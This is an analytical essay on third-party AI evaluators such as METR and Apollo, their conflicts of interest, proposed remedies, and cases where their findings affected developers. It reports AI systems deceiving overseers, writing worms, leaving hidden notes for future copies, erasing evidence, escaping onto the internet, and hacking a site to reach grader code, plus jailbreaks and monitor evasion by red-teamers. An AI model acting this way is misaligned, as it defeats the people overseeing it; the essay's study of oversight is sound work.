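When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%. The December score could still have been accurate, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power. But OpenAI's funding evidently didn't stop Epoch from publishing an unflattering score. The main harm came from the secrecy, because for over a month readers had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had any advantage on the test.

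### Free models and free computing

METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It could probably afford to buy some of the computing it now gets for free. Computing for ten investigations like the Hugging Face one, at about $400,000 each, would cost $4 million, less than 6% of METR's new commitments, though its other research also uses a lot of free computing. But money alone won't get METR an unreleased model, because only the developer can provide one.

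In early 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says in a footnote that METR's need for strong working relationships with companies still affected the project.

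METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, though it stood by its conclusions.

Leaving out a weak, barely relevant claim is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons between companies is a bigger loss to readers, who might want to know which company is the most careless. It also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether METR is gentler with some companies than others.

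*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) explains why free credits from a company create more dependence than a philanthropic grant, based on whether the provider can withdraw the resources at its discretion. A grant usually leaves the evaluator in control for as long as the funding lasts, while credits give only partial control. The paper also draws on the idea of structural capture, in which researchers feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

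Adan and colleagues applied this framework to 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the framework counts the ability to continue without a provider's permission as part of independence. But the distinction between designing tests and controlling infrastructure fits METR well. Its donors have already committed their money, but a developer could decline to share its next model.

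### Careers, shares and friendships

Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. A former employee may still feel loyal to the company or hold a grudge against it, and someone who hopes to work there later has a reason not to offend it.

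Former employees may also have kept their shares. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026. At that price, a 0.001% stake is worth nearly $10 million, which could easily matter more to an evaluator than their salary.

Staff moves between evaluators and developers can also help outside scrutiny. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who linked their dismissal from OpenAI to their contacts with evaluators, had previously worked for evaluators, Balesni at Apollo Research and Korbak at UK AISI. Former evaluators know what evaluators need to find out and may be more willing to tell them.

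Personal ties are harder to measure than shares. METR rents space at Constellation, a shared research centre (unrelated to the analyst firm) that also hosts some AI company staff. In one report, METR disclosed that some people directly involved in the evaluation "have close personal relationships with AI company staff."

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in its reports. METR weighs the skills a project requires against the potential for bias, so a researcher with a close friend at a developer might still help assess that developer if nobody else at METR had the right skills.

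Financial auditors follow stricter conflict-of-interest rules than AI evaluators do. SE Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic altogether under such rules.

That goes too far if only some of METR's staff have such ties, because the others could do the work. But METR's disclosures are too vague for readers to judge. Having a friend in the company's sales department matters much less than having a partner who leads the team under review, but "close personal relationships" could mean either. Without naming anyone, METR could say how many people on a project have such ties and whether any are with staff responsible for the work it is assessing.

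### Sacks's criticism and the monoculture

METR's ties became a political issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei cited it as the kind of evaluator that developers should embed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Other critics accused METR and Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hurt Anthropic's competitors and open-source projects. Infobae found no evidence that METR follows Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a coordinated strategy.

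Sacks is right that links exist, and METR discloses some of them. But critics disagree about which way the links would bias its reports. Critics who suspect a plan to win regulation think METR exaggerates AI's dangers, while critics close to ControlAI think evaluators play them down to keep their access. METR could do both, by overstating how dangerous AI is in general and understating how badly Anthropic handles the danger.

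METR's critical review of Anthropic in May 2026 is some evidence against favouritism. Checking whether METR judges Anthropic and its rivals equally strictly on the same questions would be a better test, but this is difficult because METR is reluctant to invite comparisons.

Academic critics worry that evaluators and company staff may form a monoculture, in which people with similar training and beliefs overlook the same problems. This could happen even if no evaluator ever did a friend a favour. According to Infobae, several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into research on the dangers of AI. Many people at the developers come from the same movement, so an evaluator and the staff it is checking may share assumptions that neither questions.

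In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn of industry and ideological capture. They argue that plans for outside verification focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday uses, such as screening job applicants. Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain from a broader market, but their concern about capture is reasonable.

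The usual reply to concerns about personal ties is that evaluators need real expertise, which probably means their careers have crossed with those of company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, made this argument to NPR.

This is convincing for the most specialised work, such as judging whether a model is hiding its aims. It is less convincing for checking whether a company ran the tests it says it ran, or whether managers ignored a warning. An experienced inspector from another industry could do much of that with technical help. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the expertise could hire subcontractors or form a consortium, which could also bring in people from outside AI safety.

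### Remedies

Each of the main proposals deals with only some of these ties:

| Remedy | Dependence it would mainly reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Payment by the developer | Need for access to unreleased models |
| Assignment by a third body | Payment, and the need for the developer's next invitation | Friendships and shared beliefs |
| Ban on other business with developers | Payment through side deals | Fees for the evaluation itself |
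| Ban on holding shares | Financial interests left over from earlier jobs | Loyalty, and donors' shares |
| Cooling-off periods | Career ties | Friendships and shared beliefs |
| Legal right to models and computing | Free access and computing | Payment and personal ties |

Kalkar and colleagues have a detailed plan for the first two. A law would make developers pay into a common fund in advance, with fees based on the amount and complexity of the evaluation they need. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. An administrator with its own governance would then choose an evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. Some of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

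Other industries already use parts of this system. American drug companies pay fees towards the regulator's review of their products, and they can't choose a more lenient regulator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer and make the firm pay. American public companies must pay a fee to support the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. The strongest evidence for combining central payment with assignment is the trial in Gujarat, where a package that included both made auditors much more honest.

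A fund that relied on voluntary contributions would protect evaluators' independence less. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to cover six years, into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on the company to contribute more. AI evaluators with a similar fund would keep the money they had if a report angered a developer, but they might worry about the next contribution.

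Even with a compulsory fund, evaluators would still depend on developers for access. If developers could refuse to share unreleased models, an evaluator assigned by the administrator might have nothing to test. The fund could pay for computing, but the law would also have to give assigned evaluators a right to the models and records they need.

Bans on evaluators' side business need careful wording. Enron's auditor had earned slightly more from other services to the company than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate. This might not affect Accenture's Claude business, whose customers are companies other than Claude's developer. The open letter's broader condition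 would cover it, because it excludes any significant commercial business with frontier developers.

Kalkar and colleagues endorse guidance that evaluators should take no part in assessing a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in it. This is one of the easier rules to apply, since people usually know what shares they own. An evaluation organization could also ask its large donors to declare their holdings in developers, which would answer part of Sacks's criticism.

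Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who leave a developer before they can audit one, and another for auditors before they can join a developer. The second is probably more useful, because it weakens auditors' incentive to please a future employer. The first keeps people with recent inside knowledge out of auditing, and the field changes so quickly that much of what they know could be out of date by the time they can start.

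These rules would do little about shared beliefs, because if all the qualified evaluators came from the same circle, it would hardly matter which of them the administrator assigned. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the common fund for training, reusable test methods and new entrants, with open, time-limited grants. These grants could help people from fields like nuclear safety or medicine learn AI evaluation without first taking a job at an AI company.

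## Have evaluators' findings changed what developers do?

As far as the critics know, no outside evaluation has ever forced a developer to do anything or constrained a model before release. That is a high bar, since an evaluation can make a model safer without forcing anyone to act. A developer may fix a flaw simply because an evaluator pointed it out. But a developer's willingness to make an easy fix is weak evidence of how it would respond if an evaluator asked for something burdensome.

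It therefore makes sense to sort the cases by how much the developer gave up to make the change. In the weakest cases, the developer changes nothing. Correcting a document or rerunning an experiment takes some staff time. Repairing or adding a safeguard is usually a bigger sacrifice, because it takes engineering work and can make the product less convenient. Delaying or withholding a release is the biggest, since the developer loses revenue while its rivals catch up.

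### The survey of 16 employees

In the February 2026 risk report that METR later criticised, Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it was the field the company understood best. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

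METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes this survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

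Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and METR replied that the accurate summary was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

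The reviewers also thought the survey encouraged reassuring answers. Employees learned from its title and opening line that the company would use it to rule out a higher level of danger, and a table of questions covered abilities "we don't expect to see". Only people who gave worrying answers received a follow-up message. METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them. METR's own experiments with programmers had already made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

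A more basic objection was that the risk report covered full automation but not the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing every researcher. Progress could still become much faster if AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report: its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field. METR could use the second kind of evidence only because Anthropic had already released the model, which the public had been using for months by May. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report. A reviewer who had to approve the model before launch would have been much closer to having only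 that report.

### Two corrected phrases

The review began on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions, one on the risk report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain revisions.

METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one employee had never directly answered the crucial question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements that the survey had asked about. Without that word, the report slightly overstated what the employees had ruled out. Because of these changes, METR dropped one significant issue and one minor issue from the updated review.

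Four significant issues and three minor ones remained, including the 50% box and the missing discussion of partial automation. METR advised Anthropic to offer an answer such as "below 1%" in future, ask more people and word the questions neutrally. Two corrected phrases after two months of work is a very small effect. Still, the public can see which criticisms led to a correction and which did not, and that has some value. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it let METR publish without redactions.

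Earlier reviews had similarly modest results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's questions also helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. METR's March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 also came in two versions, one on the text of 11 February and the other on a revised text that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

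### The next risk report

Anthropic's next risk report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, may show whether the company took the May criticism to heart. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on what the report means for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also became less confident about chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research but defended it with noticeably less conviction.

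METR would have wanted a more cautious report, but that doesn't show that METR caused the added caution. Anthropic's models had improved a great deal since February, which was enough reason to rate the risks higher, and the information about the gap in the filters came from inside the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, could request an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so when the report came out. METR reviewed two sections anyway. Its review of the misalignment section, dated 20 October, seems to have resembled the one in May. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the October review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

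The review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November, about 12 weeks after Anthropic published the report. METR released a separate study of AI-driven speedup the same day. That study drew on far better evidence than a survey of 16 people, because METR spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed around 15 key staff.

Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. This is very close to the danger that METR had accused the February report of missing, so the objection in May was substantive.

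Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thought the study showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. Readers would have trouble checking this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day of publication, writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help others go faster. He also promised the company's own analysis within weeks, including how Anthropic measured up to its framework, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security.

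A published analysis would count as a changed document. The new steps could count for more, depending on what they are and whether Anthropic had already planned them. McCandlish said that Anthropic started this work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. If that was the reason, Anthropic has probably already begun to prepare for the study's findings.

### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

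Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have come after the models were in use. Advice on OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models had to come before release because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the company cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded or take them back.

METR (2025) describes how outside reviewers assessed OpenAI's attempt to make its model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They first saw a draft paper, a description of the training data and records of a trial run on an older model. They then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR afterwards made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

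METR asked OpenAI to check that ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions, was sound, and to train its model on similar material. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten experts' scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The ProtocolQA result therefore seemed likely to matter a lot when OpenAI decided whether a model belonged in the "High" category of danger.

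OpenAI made both changes. It replaced a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran every model on the corrected one. It also had o3 plant errors in biology protocols and added these to the training data. In response to further recommendations, it separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of skill, and showed how results changed when a model could use more computing power to answer. These changes made the experiment a better imitation of what a determined attacker could do, while the results could still affect an irreversible decision.

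OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table credits it with eight:

| Type of recommendation | Adopted | Urgent ones adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's dangerous abilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 0 of 1 | none made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

OpenAI did not fully adopt one urgent recommendation, which was to state clearly what would put a model in the "High" category. It replied that it made this judgement through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share or explain them.

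OpenAI's refusal to publish thresholds is more informative than the number of recommendations it accepted. The accepted recommendations improved its experiment but left the company free to interpret the result. Published thresholds would have let outsiders say that a particular score obliged OpenAI to act.

OpenAI's guidelines also limited the reviewers to recommending additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry out each recommendation within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about safeguards. Nobody asked METR whether OpenAI should release the model. The review could therefore hardly have led to more than better testing, however alarming METR found the evidence.

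### Repairs after government testing

Government testers have had more direct effects on a product. In 2025, OpenAI prepared to launch ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. VentureBeat reports that testers found seven universal exploits, attacks that work across many kinds of forbidden request. UK AISI was among the testers and had unusual access to the agent's internal reasoning. In a separate exercise, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for risk. OpenAI's engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch.

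CAISI, the American institute, attacked the same product. It combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants text that the agent mistakes for instructions. The combination got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day of the report.

These repairs count against the critics' broader claim that no evaluation has constrained a model before release. The testers had no power to delay the launch, yet the public got a safer product. The repairs also suited OpenAI, because few people would let an agent into their email or bank account if strangers could take control of it. Software companies have fixed security bugs reported by outsiders for decades, for much the same reason. A safeguard that drove away customers would be a harder test of OpenAI's willingness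 to act on evaluators' findings.

Outside testers have also found gaps in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and the companies then partly closed those gaps.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The clearest case of an evaluator advising against a release comes from May 2025. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the model used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. When questioned about its scheming, it sometimes kept lying.

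Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But because the model schemed so often, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

Anthropic printed Apollo's advice in the system card and released a later version of the model. It said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It mainly blamed a flaw that made the early version too ready to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and which it had not yet corrected when Apollo ran the tests. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never used the ordinary instructions for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic still called the increase in this behaviour over its previous model highly concerning.

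Both sides can cite this case. Anthropic never sold the version Apollo had warned about, and it published a warning it could have left out. But Anthropic says it already knew about the problem, so Apollo's advice may have changed only the system card.

Anthropic's response was weakest after it corrected the flaw, because it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It inferred from its own tests of similar situations that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use. That may well have been right, but Apollo, which had raised the concern, never got to check. Repeating Apollo's tests on the final version was the obvious way to find out whether the fix had worked, and would have been a much smaller burden than a delay of several months. Sympathetic readers of the system card also found it strange that Anthropic didn't do this.

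### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic has held back a model for months, but Dario Amodei presents this as the company's own choice and doesn't cite an outside evaluation as the reason. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026. It offered them only to selected partners until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready, and probably gave up much of its lead over competitors by waiting.

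The wait ended on 12 June, when the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an order covering its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees. The US government had never applied export controls to AI models in this way before.

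The letter did not mention American users. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no good way to sort its users by nationality.

From outside the government, the evidence behind the order appears to have been thin. Anthropic said that officials had given it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a way around the safeguards that works only for some requests. The company called the order a misunderstanding. Fortune (2026) reported that the head of a cybersecurity company, who had seen the underlying research, said it was not meant for offensive use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order. These descriptions therefore come mainly from the company it restricted and from someone who may not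 have been impartial.

The government's process was also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the current risk of the models reaching the wrong hands. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and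 argued that it undercut efforts to govern AI worldwide.

No public account credits METR, Apollo, SecureBio or either government institute with the finding that led to the withdrawal. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it could have advised Lutnick privately, but his statement named the department's export control office. Someone outside Anthropic had apparently tested the models' safeguards, so in a loose sense an outside test did lead to a forced withdrawal. Critics can now make only the narrower claim that no published report by an established evaluator has forced a developer to stop or delay anything.

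The contrast with METR's May review is uncomfortable for defenders of evaluation. METR documented its objections in detail over two months and expected Anthropic to correct two phrases, while a spoken description of a narrow jailbreak led to the worldwide withdrawal of two models. The difference in effect evidently came from a government's willingness to use its powers and had little to do with the quality of the evidence.

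The government acted without waiting for any evaluator, which also weakens the argument that evaluators stand in the way of tougher action. If officials had asked an evaluator to reproduce the jailbreak and assess how much it helped an attacker, they might have chosen a smaller remedy than a worldwide shutdown, or been able to show why a smaller one would not have been enough.

### Credit and coincidence

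A change that follows an evaluator's finding may have had another cause. The public evidence is better for some cases than for others:

| Case | Largest visible effect | Reason to credit outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Two expected corrections to the text | Strong, since METR identified both problems |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI reran and extended an experiment | Strong, since the changes match specific recommendations |
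| ChatGPT Agent | Repairs before launch | Fairly strong, since testers supplied working attacks |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic corrected the behaviour before release | Weak, since Anthropic had seen it already |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Withdrawal for 18 days and more safeguards | None for any established evaluator |

Evaluators most plausibly caused the small and medium changes in what developers do. When the stakes were higher, either the company already knew about the problem or someone else had the power to act.

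An evaluator's effect on repairs depends mostly on how many of its findings the developer would have made anyway. Developers could also use this overlap to estimate how many flaws remain, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer's staff find 20 flaws in a model and an evaluator, working separately, finds 10, of which the staff already knew about 8. The evaluator has found only 2 new flaws, but the overlap suggests that the staff find about 80% of the flaws. The model would then have about 25 flaws, with only about 3 still undiscovered.

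If the staff had known about only 2 of the evaluator's 10 flaws, the evaluator would have added 8. The staff's 20 flaws would then be about 20% of the total, so the model would have around 100, and 72 would still be waiting for somebody to find them. As a formula:

total flaws ≈ (found by staff × found by evaluator) / found by both

When an evaluator finds few flaws that the company missed, that may therefore be good evidence that the company's own testing is thorough. If it finds many, readers have reason to worry about what both sides missed. Estimating the total number of flaws from this overlap assumes that the two searches are unrelated. If both sides tend to find the easy flaws, the true total is higher than the estimate. Anthropic says Apollo's findings on Claude Opus 4 largely matched its own, which is closer to the first case, but outsiders can't check this because they don't have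 each side's list of flaws.

Some effects leave no public trace. A developer that expects METR to read its risk report may remove a weak argument before sending it, which leaves METR less to correct. Evaluators may also persuade a developer in a private meeting to drop a plan that nobody else hears about. Confidentiality can hide even the effects that an evaluator wants to describe. When METR wrote up the gpt-oss review, it compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded on the "High" threshold. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because drafts are confidential.

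Public evidence might understate how useful evaluators are, because some of their effects are never disclosed. But it probably also overstates their usefulness in some cases, since a company has more reason to announce that it fixed a flaw within a day than that it ignored a warning. Defenders of evaluators therefore cannot assume that undisclosed cases would strengthen their argument.

For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI and METR each published a count of the recommendations that OpenAI had adopted, and the two counts differed by only one. If developers published such a count for every evaluation, and said whether they had known about each problem before the evaluation and whether the evaluator had tested the fix, readers could judge an evaluator's influence without relying on either side's impression of it. Most of that information would reveal no trade secrets.

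## What have policymakers and the public learned from evaluators?

Evaluators who cannot make a developer do anything may still be useful to people who can, such as legislators and regulators. They could supply facts about AI systems, ideas for rules, or experts whom officials can consult. A fact helps if it bears on a decision and officials could not easily have got it elsewhere. Evaluators deserve credit for an idea only if there is some evidence that rule-makers got it from them, since several people often have similar ideas at about the same time. Advice is the hardest to judge, because officials seldom say whose advice they followed.

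### Inside four companies

The best evidence that evaluators supply new facts is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR says each company gave it access to that company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

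METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies could not veto the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. Any company could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and dropped out.

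METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But it thought they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sets out the findings and where the evidence came from:

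| Question | Main finding | Evidence that only the companies could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents finished some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth | Access to internal models; how staff used agents |
| Motive | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios | Incidents that companies reported privately |
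| Opportunity | Monitoring caught many cases of bad behaviour, but someone could disable or fool it | Details of model design and monitoring systems; three weeks inside Anthropic |

Outsiders could have worked out some of this, since anyone can test a public model and some of the incidents came from system cards. But the evidence about opportunity was mostly new. METR learned from details of the models' architecture that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. This matters because a monitor that reads a model's notes can catch a complicated plan only if the model has to write the plan out. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the notes to look legible, a claim METR had to take largely on trust.

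METR's employee at Anthropic played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the employee's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. A reader who knew only that the attack worked would worry too much, but a reader who didn't know this might not realise how much depends on models continuing to think in readable notes.

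The report also documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In one, an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence.

Knowing the upper limit on the danger is probably more useful to a policymaker than knowing about any single incident. An official who hears only about deceptive agents cannot tell whether to ask for better monitoring or an emergency shutdown. METR assessed that limit for four companies at once, and says that this project did not need caveats that its earlier ones had needed. It also separated its judgement of the present from its forecast.

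But METR depended on the companies to tell it about many of the incidents. In September 2026, another group of researchers found that OpenAI agents had escaped onto the open internet from May onwards and used a German website as a message board. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), the researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about this and had never disclosed it. The episode began after METR's assessment period, so METR did not miss it. But a company that keeps an incident from the public could also keep it from an evaluator, and the public learned about this one from researchers OpenAI had not invited to investigate.

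### A report for governments

Evaluators' results have also reached governments through the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In several chapters, they use METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months.

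They also reproduce UK AISI's test of the skills a model would need to copy itself without help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but had more mixed results on other steps. A paper by Apollo researchers is one source for the report's warning that outsiders know little about models that companies use only internally. The paper's first author, Charlotte Stix, was in the report's writing group, and UK AISI staff helped run the report's secretariat.

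Evaluators' work reaches documents written for ministers, but it is much harder to show that it changed any minister's decision. Bengio and colleagues summarise evidence and deliberately make no policy recommendations.

Comparing their report with METR's also shows how much difference private access can make. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues projected that if AI systems kept improving at the current rate, by 2030 they would complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. METR's assessment, which began that month, found agents already completing projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. The two reports define the work slightly differently, and the international one relied on older, mostly public evidence. Still, a minister who read only the international report would have had a badly outdated picture of what companies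 were using.

### Painter's testimony

On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. In his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems doing.

The hearing's central example was the Hugging Face break-in, which METR and Redwood had investigated. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter told senators OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated. OpenAI had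 at first indicated that the agents broke in to cheat on the test, but the outside investigators found that the agents already knew how to cheat and that most of those involved were after the source code of the software that would grade them.

Sam Altman had declined an invitation to the hearing, so METR was apparently the only witness that had examined the agents' records. It gave the senators facts that no other witness could give first-hand. Without METR, the senators would have had to rely on OpenAI's written account or on experts who had read about the incident.

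It is less clear that those facts changed what anyone wanted to do. Painter asked the government and companies to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave. Several lawmakers supported more public reporting of incidents, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). But Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, kept returning to a different remedy, making developers pay for the damage their products cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing down would help China, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China would let rogue agents operate unchecked. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

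Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also testified, and one of his answers shows how a technical finding can change when it is retold. Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." He explained that a year earlier, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that people could not fully understand.

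The warning was fair, but METR had reported in May that the most advanced models still relied on natural language for hard tasks, so monitoring their reasoning would probably work. Both statements can be true, because a model's reasoning can contain some unreadable passages and still be readable elsewhere. But a senator who remembered only the short answer might conclude that this kind of monitoring had already failed.

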